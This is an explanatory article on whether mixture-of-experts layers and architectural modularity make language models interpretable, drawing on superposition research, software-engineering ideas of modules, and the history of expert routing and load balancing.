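# Can architectural modularity make AI systems interpretable by design?

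## What is inside a neural network, and why is it hard to read?

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. The networks behind today's chatbots have billions of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts automatically, without anyone assigning a role to any of them. Most interpretability work analyzes a network after it has been trained. Some researchers instead change the architecture, the plan of which parts a network has and how they connect, hoping that a person could then study the parts one at a time. The most common architecture with separate parts is the mixture of experts (MoE), which splits some layers into many small networks and runs only a few of them on each piece of text. Engineers adopted it to save computation. Researchers disagree about whether it also makes networks easier to understand and oversee, and about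 whether removing most of a network's connections does.

### The transformer layer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is the sum of the token's first vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

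Each layer has two halves. Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. The feed-forward layer then works on each token alone. Writing r for the stream:

new r = r + attention update + feed-forward update

Inside the feed-forward layer, a matrix turns the stream vector x into a longer list of numbers, a simple function acts on each number separately, and a second matrix shortens the list to the stream's width. If the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, its output is h = ReLU(W₁x), and the layer's update to the stream is W₂h. The entries of h are the neurons. Many current models use a variant with three matrices. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token.

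The shared stream makes it harder to find separate parts in the network. Any layer can read what any earlier layer wrote, so even distant layers are in effect connected, and multiplying their matrices together gives the strength of the connection. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has.

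### Features and superposition

Some neurons in a neural network each stand for one thing, but they seem to be rare in large language models, so researchers can't read a model just by listing what each neuron represents. They look instead for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, usually as directions in its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). "Feature" is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) settled on a working definition of a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they conceded that this is slightly circular.

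Their main idea is that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. Suppose a network has two dimensions and wants to record three things about a token: that the text is in French, that the token belongs to a formula, and that it is a surname. Three directions at right angles do not fit in a plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart do:

- French: (1, 0)
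- formula: (−0.5, 0.87)
- surname: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a token as a vector, which is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of that vector with the feature's direction, multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results.

| Features present | Stored vector | Readings: French, formula, surname | Readings after ReLU |
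|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and formula | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5s in the first row are interference: French alone changes the readings of the other two features. ReLU sets these negative values to zero, so the final reading is perfect. When two features are present, each reads at half strength, and when all three are present, every reading is zero. Each feature here has two thirds of a dimension by the measure in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and the triangle is one of the shapes that small networks learned when all features were equally important and equally rare.

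Storing three features as a triangle in two dimensions works well when the features are rare. If each feature occurs independently on one token in a hundred, two or more coincide on about 3 tokens in 10,000. A network that gave French and formula a dimension each would miss surnames on 100 tokens in 10,000. If each feature occurred on half of all tokens, two or more would coincide on half of all tokens, and the triangle would be a poor choice. Trained networks show the same pattern. Elhage and colleagues gave a tiny network five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

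The same arrangement makes the network hard to read. In the example, the first coordinate is −0.5 for both a formula and a surname, so that coordinate alone doesn't show which is present. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things in this way is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. In another of the 2022 experiments, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were always present, every neuron responded to one feature. When each feature was present one time in a thousand, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At frequencies in between, many neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others, so they looked monosemantic only in their strongest responses.

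Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) surveyed about 300 works in *Toward Transparent AI*. They warn that interpretations of polysemantic neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete, and that attackers can exploit such neurons. A larger problem for safety is that someone who cannot list all of a network's features cannot show that a worrying one is absent.

These results come from very small networks trained on artificial data, and their authors were unsure how far they carry over. The amount of superposition also depends on more than architecture. In similar toy models, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that adjusting weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, raised or lowered superposition. A difference in superposition between two trained models may therefore come from how they were trained rather than from their architecture.

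### Mixture-of-experts layers

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with N smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. Its output is

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for every expert it does not pick. The name "expert" promises nothing about expertise.

The small models in *Sticky Routing* (2026) have four experts, with two active for each token. In a model like this, a token might have the stream vector x = (1, 1). The router holds one vector per expert, and the dot product of that vector with x is the expert's score. A softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. The router keeps the two largest and rescales them to sum to one.

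| Expert | Router vector | Score | Softmax | Weight g | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 | not computed |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.61 | 0.73 | (1, 2) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.03 | 0 | not computed |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 | (3, −1) |

The layer adds 0.73 × (1, 2) + 0.27 × (3, −1) = (1.54, 1.19) to the residual stream. The next token may go to a different pair.

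Router designs vary. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese lab Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 16 of its 896 experts, according to Kimi's launch page. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes the model's router as scoring each expert separately, instead of using a softmax, and adding a correction specific to each expert before choosing the top 16. It also describes two shared experts that run on every token. Most MoE training also includes load balancing, which pushes the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts.

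An MoE has both a total and an active parameter count because most of its experts are idle at any moment. The parameters in its experts grow with the number of experts it has, while the expert computation per token grows with the number that run (*Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, 2026). One example is OLMoE, a fully open research model (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, *OLMoE*, 2024). *SLEM* (2026) reports that it has 16 layers of 64 experts, with eight active in each layer, a stream width of 2,048 and 1,024 neurons per expert. Each expert has three matrices of 2,048 by 1,024, or about 6.3 million parameters. That makes 6.4 billion parameters in all the experts and 0.8 billion in the active ones. Attention, vocabulary and the rest add roughly half a billion to both counts, which gives 6.9 billion total and 1.3 billion active parameters.

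The total and active parameter counts of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can change independently. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) records that the developers increased the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256 between two versions of the A.X model but kept the active parameters at 33 billion. The newer version has 688 billion parameters in total. Anyone comparing an MoE with a dense model "of the same size" therefore has to specify whether they mean total or active parameters.

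People call MoE models sparse because only some of a layer's experts run on each token. This routing sparsity is measured by the share of experts that run, which is one in eight for OLMoE and about one in 56 for Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 is sparser. Weight sparsity means that most connection weights are zero, whatever the input. Activation sparsity means that few neurons or features are non-zero on a given input, as with the rare features in the example above. A model can have one kind of sparsity without the others. For example, an MoE can route very sparsely even if every weight in its experts is in use. Weight sparsity also doesn't guarantee readable neurons. Räuker and colleagues report that it makes the relationships between neurons much simpler to analyse, but they cite a study of pruned networks in which the individual neurons became no more interpretable.

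### Four tools for reading a network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has a direction, and training penalises the SAE both for inaccurate rewriting and for using many latents at once. Ideally, an SAE trained on the French example would find the three directions and identify which are present. But someone has to choose the size of the dictionary, and an SAE with a fourth latent could point it at (0.5, 0.87) and use it alone to represent "French formula", because the penalty is smaller for one active latent than for two. The rewriting is also never exact, and the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts this against the method. Each layer of a model also needs its own training run, which takes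 a lot of compute.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept, such as "this token is a verb", from a model's activations. In k-sparse probing, the classifier uses only the k neurons whose average activation differs most between examples with the concept and examples without it. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) uses this method to measure polysemanticity, reasoning that if one neuron is enough to predict a concept, the network probably has a neuron dedicated to it. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because a neuron can detect verbs very well in the test examples and also fire for something those examples do not contain. A probe can also succeed because the information is present in the activations, even if the model does not use it.

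Ablation tests what a model uses a component for. The experimenter switches the component off, often by setting its output to zero, and checks what the model can no longer do. If only one neuron in an image classifier detects dogs, switching it off should make the classifier worse at recognizing dogs and at nothing else. The result can depend on the context and on what else is switched off, and a component may look useless if a working duplicate remains. When ablating an expert, the experimenter must also decide whether to send its tokens to the next expert in the router's ranking or leave them without a replacement.

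Automatic labelling uses language models to describe what components respond to. One model, the explainer, is given snippets of text on which a component was highly active and writes a short description of what they have in common. Another, the scorer, uses that description to predict whether the component is active on new snippets, and its accuracy becomes the label's score. This makes it possible to label hundreds of components, but the labels depend heavily on which snippets the explainer is given. Herbst and colleagues point out that a large router weight is a poor basis for choosing an expert's snippets, because the expert may receive a token and then write almost nothing to the stream. Labels based on the strongest responses can also mislead, because some neurons that seem to respond to one concept at their highest activations respond to other things at lower ones.

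### By design or post hoc

All four tools are post hoc when researchers apply them to a model that nobody designed to be readable. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, with working parts that a person can read directly. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) probably gives the most useful version of this idea for modular networks. Lipton called a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation in it has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree corresponds to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". He did not think this was easy to achieve. In a linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can change sign depending on whether the model also includes the patient's age, so the intuitive explanation of one part may hold only given the other parts. He also thought that an unwieldy rule list could be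 less transparent than a compact neural network, a concern about size that also applies to a network with 896 experts in a single layer.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for building models this way. It argues against explaining one model with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so the imitation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases. It can also agree for the wrong reasons. For example, a rule about race may easily imitate a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, because the three are correlated, but the rule would misdescribe what the model computes.

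Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool in the US justice system that uses more than 130 factors and predicts reoffending no better than three rules about age and past crimes. This part of her argument applies poorly to language models, because she made it chiefly for tables of data whose columns already mean something, and a stream of tokens has no such columns. Her argument about imitation applies better. It covers SAEs, which approximate a model's activations, but is much less relevant to ablation, which intervenes on the model itself.

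Gao and colleagues classify designs by whether the interpretable components are part of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. They count mixture-of-experts (MoE) models among the designs that meet this test. Experts are part of the computation, but so are the neurons of a dense model, and whether anyone can say what an expert does is a separate, empirical question.

Elhage and colleagues expected MoE models to have less superposition than ordinary networks. They thought that removing superposition from an ordinary network would be fairly achievable but would greatly reduce performance, because a fixed number of neurons would then hold fewer features. An MoE can have many more neurons for the same computation, since neurons that matter only for German need not run on French text, and so it has less need to make features share neurons. They offered MoE models as an example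 of how a competitive model without superposition might be possible, but did not claim that they were the right path.

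## What makes a part of a system a module?

A module has to be more than a separate block, because a computer program can consist entirely of separate blocks and still make sense only as a whole. People often call the experts in an MoE layer modules, but being separate blocks of parameters isn't enough to make them modules. Between 1962 and 1974, researchers in administration and software engineering worked out what else a block needs to be a module. Their criteria also apply to neural networks, although neural networks lack some of the conditions behind those criteria.

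### Strong links inside, weak links between

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon looked for properties that firms, molecules and organisms share. One is near-decomposability, which means that the parts fall into groups and interact strongly within each group, with weak but not negligible interactions between groups. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions that split each room into cubicles insulate badly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within a room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days the temperature has evened out across the whole building.

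Simon wrote the heat flows as a matrix, where rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat passes from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. If cubicles in the same room are listed together, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. In any system with such a matrix, each group of components behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, a group depends on the others only in aggregate, so after the first few hours one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

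This makes a system easier to understand because people can ignore most of the possible interactions. One hundred parts form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and if any pair may interact, someone has to check them all. If the parts are instead split into ten groups of ten, and each group affects the others only through one narrow interface, such as a room's average temperature, there are 495 pairs to check, a tenth as many. Each group has 45 internal pairs, and the ten interfaces form another 45. For interactions among three parts at a time, the reduction is larger, from 161,700 triples to 1,320.

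Grouping the parts saves nothing unless the interfaces between groups are narrow. If individual parts of one group can still affect individual parts of another, the 4,500 pairs that cross group boundaries remain.

### Two ways to cut the same program

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, showed how much depends on where a designer draws the boundaries. His example is a program that makes a keyword index. It takes lines of text, forms every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. For the line "neural networks learn" it would print:

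- learn neural networks
- networks learn neural
- neural networks learn

A reader can then look up the line under any of its words.

Parnas first divided the program by following a flowchart. One module reads the lines into memory, packing four characters into each machine word. Others build a table of the shifts, sort it and print the result, and a master module calls them in turn. Each module has an obvious job, but they all work directly on tables in shared memory, so their programmers must know exactly how those tables are laid out.

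His alternative adds a module for storing lines, and only this module depends on the storage format. Other modules get a character by calling CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character c of word w in line r. The module for circular shifts offers a similar function, so the sorting module works the same way whether the program stores a table of shifts or computes each character on request. Parnas called this principle, that each module hides a design decision from the rest of the program, information hiding. He compared the two designs on five decisions that were likely to change.

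| Decision that changes | Modules to rewrite: flowchart design | Modules to rewrite: information hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a word | All | Line storage |
| Indexing the shifts instead of storing them | Shifts, sorting, output | Shifts |
| Sorting everything in advance | Sorting, output | Sorting |

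Both designs have separate parts, but only information hiding confines each of these changes to one part. Parnas thought it also made the program easier to understand. To follow the output module in the flowchart design, a programmer has to learn something about the input, shift and sorting modules, because their algorithms constrain the tables it prints. He called this a subjective judgment and did not measure it. He also found a mistake in his own interface for the shifts, which fixed their order even though no other module needed it to be fixed. This suggests that interfaces need some care even in a small program, since he thought a good programmer could write this one in a week or two.

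### Coupling and cohesion

Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974), in *Structured design*, gave programmers two terms for judging modular designs, coupling and cohesion. Coupling is how strongly a connection ties two modules together. It increases when the connection is complicated, when it refers to something inside a module instead of the module as a whole, and when it carries instructions as well as data. Cohesion, which they also called binding, is how closely the elements inside one module belong together. Their scale for cohesion has six levels, from coincidental, where the elements have no meaningful relation, to functional, where they all serve a single function.

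The 1974 paper "Structured Design" suggests checking a module's cohesion by writing one sentence about what the module does. If the sentence needs a comma or a second verb, the module probably has more than one function. "Compute square root" is a good sign, while "edit all data" is a bad one because it names no specific object.

Shared data is a major source of coupling in their account. When several modules use a common area of memory, each becomes coupled to all the others, even if their jobs are unrelated. If M modules share N data items, a change or an error can spread along N × M × (M − 1) direct paths. Three modules that share 25 variables have 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 such paths. The remedy is to pass each module only the data it needs, or at least to split the common area so that fewer modules share each piece.

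### The residual stream as shared data

Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so the stream closely resembles a common area of memory. In OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts each, an expert can affect only experts in later layers. There are 120 pairs of layers, each with 64 × 64 pairs of experts, for a total of 491,520 pairs of experts. The first expert in each pair can affect the second through any of the stream's 2,048 entries, which gives about a billion paths, even without counting attention.

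This number is an upper limit, and the real coupling could be much weaker. Elhage and colleagues point out that layers can keep their messages apart by using different subspaces (sets of directions) of the stream. An attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to the stream without interacting, but the architecture doesn't enforce this separation. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and heads delete what earlier layers wrote by reading it and adding its negative, much as one module in a program might clear global variables set by another.

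Programmers can at least search a program for the name of a shared variable, but the residual stream has no such names. In theory, an engineer could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no single coordinate needs to mean anything. In practice, some coordinates do have special significance, though they come without descriptions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes their special significance to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

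Routers create another kind of coupling. The output an expert adds to the stream reaches the routers of later layers and influences which experts run there. This resembles Stevens and colleagues' "control coupling", which they ranked as stronger than a connection that passes only data.

Parts that share information can still be specialised. According to global neuronal workspace theory, specialised processes in the brain exchange information through a common broadcast system. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports a counterpart in a language model. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes this counterpart as a reportable "J-space" in a band of intermediate layers, with several close similarities to the human workspace. A space like this might be a good place to look for an interface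 between parts, although no designer specified it as one.

No one decides what each part of a transformer should hide. Parnas advised designers to list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then hide each one in its own module. The developers of a typical mixture-of-experts model choose the number and size of the experts, and training determines what goes into them. Assigning the contents by hand would be hard. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) observes that people usually have a poor understanding of the problems they give to neural networks, which makes it difficult to find meaningful subproblems. Some researchers build networks from named modules with readable interfaces, but they need to know a sensible division of the task beforehand. A transformer's layers are steps in a sequence, like the boxes of a flowchart,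 and Parnas considered a flowchart almost always the wrong starting point for dividing a system into modules.

### Four tests

There is no agreed definition of modularity in deep learning. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found that authors typically pick one or two of its usual properties and call a system modular if it has them. Two papers can therefore both report a modular network and mean quite different things. It is clearer to ask about four properties separately:

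- Separation: few connections, or only weak ones, link the part to the others. This is Simon's near-decomposability, or low coupling.
- Specialisation: each part has its own job. This corresponds to high cohesion.
- Independence: someone can use, remove or change the part alone, for instance by running only some of a model's experts. Parnas's five changes test for this.
- Legibility: a person can say correctly what the part does. The one-sentence check of Stevens and colleagues is an early version.

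Separation is probably the easiest to measure. Amer and Maul describe a standard score, Q, from Newman's work on networks. Q is the share of connections that fall inside groups, minus the share expected inside them if the connections were random but each node kept the same number of them. For two triangles joined by one link, six of the seven links are inside a triangle, and half of the seven would be expected there by chance, so Q = 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. If all six nodes count as one group, Q is zero.

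A high Q shows only that groups exist. The groups may need to be extremely separate before they specialise. Sun and Guyon describe an experiment by Béna and Goodman in which a network with two parallel modules had to determine whether two digits had the same parity (both odd or both even). The modules specialised when there were extremely few connections between them, but their functions became entangled with even a moderate number.

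The software literature has examples of parts that pass one test and fail another. The sorting module in Parnas's flowchart design is specialised, since it only sorts, but it isn't independent, because programmers must rewrite it if they change how characters are packed. Stevens and colleagues describe a module that returns zero and one on alternate calls. Anyone can understand that description, so the module is legible. But it isn't independent either, because if two users share it and one makes an odd number of calls, the other gets the wrong values.

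Similar cases are easy to imagine in an MoE. Two experts might be near-copies, so that removing either one does no harm. Each would pass a removal test for independence, although neither has a distinct function. Another expert might run only on chemistry text, and removing it might harm only the model's performance on chemistry. That expert would be specialised and, at least by the removal test, independent. But someone could label it "chemistry" because of when it runs and still have no idea what it computes.

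### How far the comparison with software goes

The best argument for the comparison is that modular structure can arise without a designer. Simon illustrated this with two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and combines them ten at a time, so he loses little work when he is interrupted. If each step has a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus takes thousands of times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster when stable intermediate forms exist, and that this helps explain why so many natural systems are made of parts within parts.

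Neural networks show some sign of this too. Sun and Guyon cite Filan and colleagues, who clustered the neurons of image classifiers by the strength of their connections. In some of the trained networks, connections were stronger within clusters than between them. But the watchmaker argument is a weak explanation for this. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together in small steps, and an interruption doesn't make the network fall apart, so it has no obvious need for stable subassemblies.

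Stevens and colleagues found that existing programs are hard to divide into modules without adding complexity, because their code usually overlaps. If the same is true of trained networks, it is better to build the divisions in from the start than to look for them afterwards.

The most serious objection comes from Parnas's own paper. He noted that his two designs could produce the same running program after assembly, differing only in the versions that people use to document, change and understand it. He also expected an efficient version of the information-hiding design to mix code from different modules, so the boundaries might not be clear in the final program. A trained network exists only as a running program, without the source code or documentation in which Parnas's modules were visible. It might have a modular description that nobody can see in its weights, and its visible blocks,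 such as experts, might not match that description. The comparison with software is therefore a good reason to test whether experts are modules rather than assume that they are.

Near-decomposability also relies on weak links having small effects. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on his later work, identifies non-linear causation as a problem for the idea. MoE routers are an example. If two experts have scores of 1.00 and 0.99 and only one place is left, a change of 0.02 in one score can replace one whole expert with the other. A slight influence from a distant part of the network can then have a large effect.

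Software engineers and interpretability researchers also want different things from a module. Stevens and colleagues praised "black-boxness", the idea that a programmer should be able to use a module without knowing what is inside it. This makes sense when someone has specified what the module should do and can check that it does it. But people who oversee an AI model may need to find out whether a part also does something nobody specified, so hidden contents are a problem for them. Even if the experts of an MoE had narrow interfaces, someone would still have to look inside each one.

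## What were early mixtures of experts for, and what did the experts learn?

The researchers who introduced mixtures of experts wanted the experts to specialise. When one network learns several subtasks, the weight changes that help with one subtask can interfere with the others, so the network learns slowly and does badly on new cases. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) gave the work to several small networks instead, so that a mistake on one subtask would mostly change the weights of one network. An earlier system could do this if someone had divided the task beforehand. In the 1991 system, training finds the division and also produces a gating network that decides which expert handles each case. Later work usually calls the gating network a router.

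### Cooperation and competition

Whether the experts specialise depends on how the error is measured. Suppose that d is the correct output for some case, oᵢ is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is the share that the router gives to expert i. The shares sum to one. Earlier systems blended the outputs and compared the blend with the correct output:

cooperative error = ‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖²

Jacobs and colleagues proposed comparing each expert with the correct output separately, then averaging the errors:

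competitive error = Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖²

For example, say the correct output is 1, and two experts with equal shares output 3 and −1. The blend is 1, so the cooperative error is zero even though both experts are wrong. The competitive error is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, and training on it moves each expert towards 1. Under the cooperative error, the direction one expert moves depends on the other's output. If the second expert's output drops from −1 to −2, the blend drops to 0.5, and training pushes the first expert up from 3, further from the correct answer. Experts trained on the cooperative error would fail the test of independence, because each one's output makes sense only as a correction to the other's.

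The competitive error also trains the router to favor one expert. Suppose the target is 1 and two experts with equal shares output 1.5 and −1. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 4, and the weighted average is 2.125. Training increases an expert's share of a case when its error is below this average and reduces it when its error is above, so the first expert's share grows. With a larger share, it also learns more from similar cases and gets better at them, so the system tends to end up with a single expert for each case.

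In their experiments, Jacobs and colleagues used a variant that performed better:

E = −log Σ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²)

The difference matters most early in training, when the shares are still equal. The plain competitive error moves each expert in proportion to its share times its distance from the answer. The outputs 1.5 and −1 are 0.5 and 2 away from the answer, so the worse expert learns four times as fast as the better one (0.5 × 2 against 0.5 × 0.5). The variant replaces the shares with weights that also reflect how well each expert fits the case. Here the weights are 0.87 and 0.13, so the better expert learns faster, at 0.43 against 0.27.

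### Vowels, payloads and trees

In their small 1991 experiment, Jacobs and colleagues trained mixtures of four or eight experts to tell four vowels apart using the first two resonant frequencies of a recorded voice. Each expert could separate vowels only with one straight line through the plane of those two frequencies. The mixtures were trained on 50 speakers and tested on another 25. They got 90% of the test cases right, the same as ordinary networks with a similar number of parameters, but needed only about half as many passes through the training data.

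In one run, one expert separated the vowels of "heed" and "hid", while two others together formed the slightly curved boundary between the remaining two vowels. What these experts had learned was legible, mainly because each was a line on a two-dimensional plot. In every run, all but two or three of the experts ended up with shares of effectively zero. This did no harm, and in a follow-up study, *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) thought that losing unneeded experts partly explained why mixtures did well on new speakers.

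Nowlan and Hinton used recordings of ten vowels. They always gave the experts only the resonant frequencies, but varied what the router received. When the router received the same frequencies, the experts divided the vowels by tongue position, and one expert always handled all four front vowels. When the router received the speaker's identity instead, the experts divided the speakers. In a typical run, 84% of the men went to one expert and 87% of the children to another, while the women were spread over several. Both divisions are sensible and came from the same recordings, so the experts' specialities depend on the information available to the router as well as on the task.

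The same caution applies to a well-known experiment by Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*. Their system had to either identify an object on a simulated retina or report its location. Locating the object was simple enough for a network without a hidden layer, and in every run the one expert without a hidden layer took that task, while a larger expert took identification. Training matched each task to a suitable network, but the router's only input was a label saying which task to perform, so it could not have divided the cases in any other way. A second experiment, with a simulated robot arm, is better evidence that a division can emerge from training. The router received a label for each payload but not its mass, and different experts still came to handle payloads of different mass, such as light, medium or heavy ones.

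Jordan and Jacobs (1994), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, arranged the routers in a tree. A router at the top divides each case among branches, and a router in each branch divides it among experts. With two levels, the output is

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Σⱼ gⱼ|ᵢ μᵢⱼ

where gᵢ is the share of branch i, gⱼ|ᵢ is the share of expert j within that branch, and μᵢⱼ is the expert's output. Training alternates between two steps. The first estimates, for every training case, how likely each expert is to have produced the correct answer, given the routers' shares and how close the expert came. The second refits each expert to the cases, weighted by these probabilities, and refits the routers to predict the probabilities.

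Jordan and Jacobs tested the method on a simulated robot arm with four joints. A tree of 16 experts reached a relative error of 0.10 in 35 passes through the data, where 1 is the error from always predicting the average. An ordinary network reached 0.09, but it took 5,500 passes, and half of its runs failed to reach a reasonable error. They also plotted how the cases divided at each node. At the start of training, most cases were split about evenly between the branches, and by the end most went almost entirely one way. The trained tree was therefore close to a decision tree, which Lipton used as an example of a model with intuitive parts. However, each of its splits depends on a weighted sum of twelve positions, velocities and torques, which is much harder to put into words than "blood pressure over 150".

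### From dividing a task to buying capacity

In these early systems the mixture was the whole model, so people could check each expert's output as an answer. Later researchers used mixtures as layers within deeper networks, where each expert outputs a vector for the following layers to use, and there is no known correct vector to compare it with.

The purpose also changed. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) wanted to add parameters without a matching increase in computation, because the number of parameters limits how much a network can absorb from its training data. They placed an MoE layer between two layers of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network common in language processing before transformers. Their router adds random noise to each expert's score, then runs only the k experts with the highest scores, a method called top-k routing.

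To measure how much the extra capacity helped, they trained models with different numbers of experts but about the same amount of computation per word, with four experts active each time. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 45.0 with only four experts in total and 34.1, or 24% lower, with 4,096. On a larger dataset of 100 billion words, adding experts kept helping up to 65,536, but the model with 131,072 did slightly worse.

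Top-k routing keeps some of the competition in the 1991 design, since experts compete to be among the few selected. But an MoE layer adds up the selected experts' outputs, and the model's error depends on the sum. The relationship among these experts resembles the cooperative arrangement that Jacobs and colleagues had tried to avoid. Two experts that are often selected together could learn to correct each other's errors, and either one might then be hard to interpret alone.

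Without further measures, the router tends to choose the same few experts every time. Shazeer and colleagues explained this as a feedback loop in which the favoured experts get more training and improve faster, so the router sends them even more inputs. Idle experts were harmless in the vowel experiments, but they defeat the purpose when the aim is to use more parameters. Uneven use also slows training when the experts are on different processors, because the other processors have to wait for the one with the busiest expert.

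The 2017 remedy added two penalties to the training objective, one for uneven total router weight across experts and one for uneven numbers of inputs. In a model with 256 experts and neither penalty, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load, and perplexity was 39.8. With both penalties, the busiest expert had 1.14 times the average load, and perplexity was 35.6. Some balancing therefore improves the model as well as hardware use. It is probably also necessary for specialisation, since a layer that sends everything to the same few experts has hardly any division of labour.

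### How balancing can prevent specialisation

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, simplified the design by sending each token to one expert and using a single balancing penalty, which later models widely adopted:

load-balancing loss = α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives to expert i. The constant α, set to 0.01, keeps the penalty small compared with the main text-prediction objective. Without α, the penalty for perfectly even routing over four experts is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If every token goes to one expert, and the router gives that expert an average probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, the penalty is 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the probability that the router gives to overused experts.

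The formula doesn't specify which tokens to count, and this choice matters a lot for specialisation. The table shows the loss without α for two hypothetical routers on four documents of equal length: some code, a legal contract, a recipe and a poem. One router sends each document to its own expert, with the probabilities above. The other spreads the tokens of every document evenly across the experts.

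| Router | Loss within each document | Loss over all four documents |
|---|---|---|
| One expert per document | 2.8 | 1 |
| Every document spread evenly | 1 | 1 |

The two routers are equally balanced over all four documents. But if training calculates the loss for each document separately, it penalises the router whose experts specialise by subject.

This is close to what happens in practice. Training divides each large batch of text among many processors, which work through it in micro-batches that often contain only a few passages. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that most open training software calculates the balancing loss within each micro-batch and then averages the results. Since a micro-batch often comes from a single subject area, the router has to spread even specialised text over all the experts.

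They changed this by sharing each expert's token count between processors, so that the loss applied to the global batch. This improved all three models they trained, which had 3.4, 15 and 43 billion total parameters. For example, the 15-billion-parameter model's perplexity fell from 5.78 to 5.60, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 48% to 54%. For the smallest model, balancing over eight passages instead of two helped more than running six experts per token instead of four.

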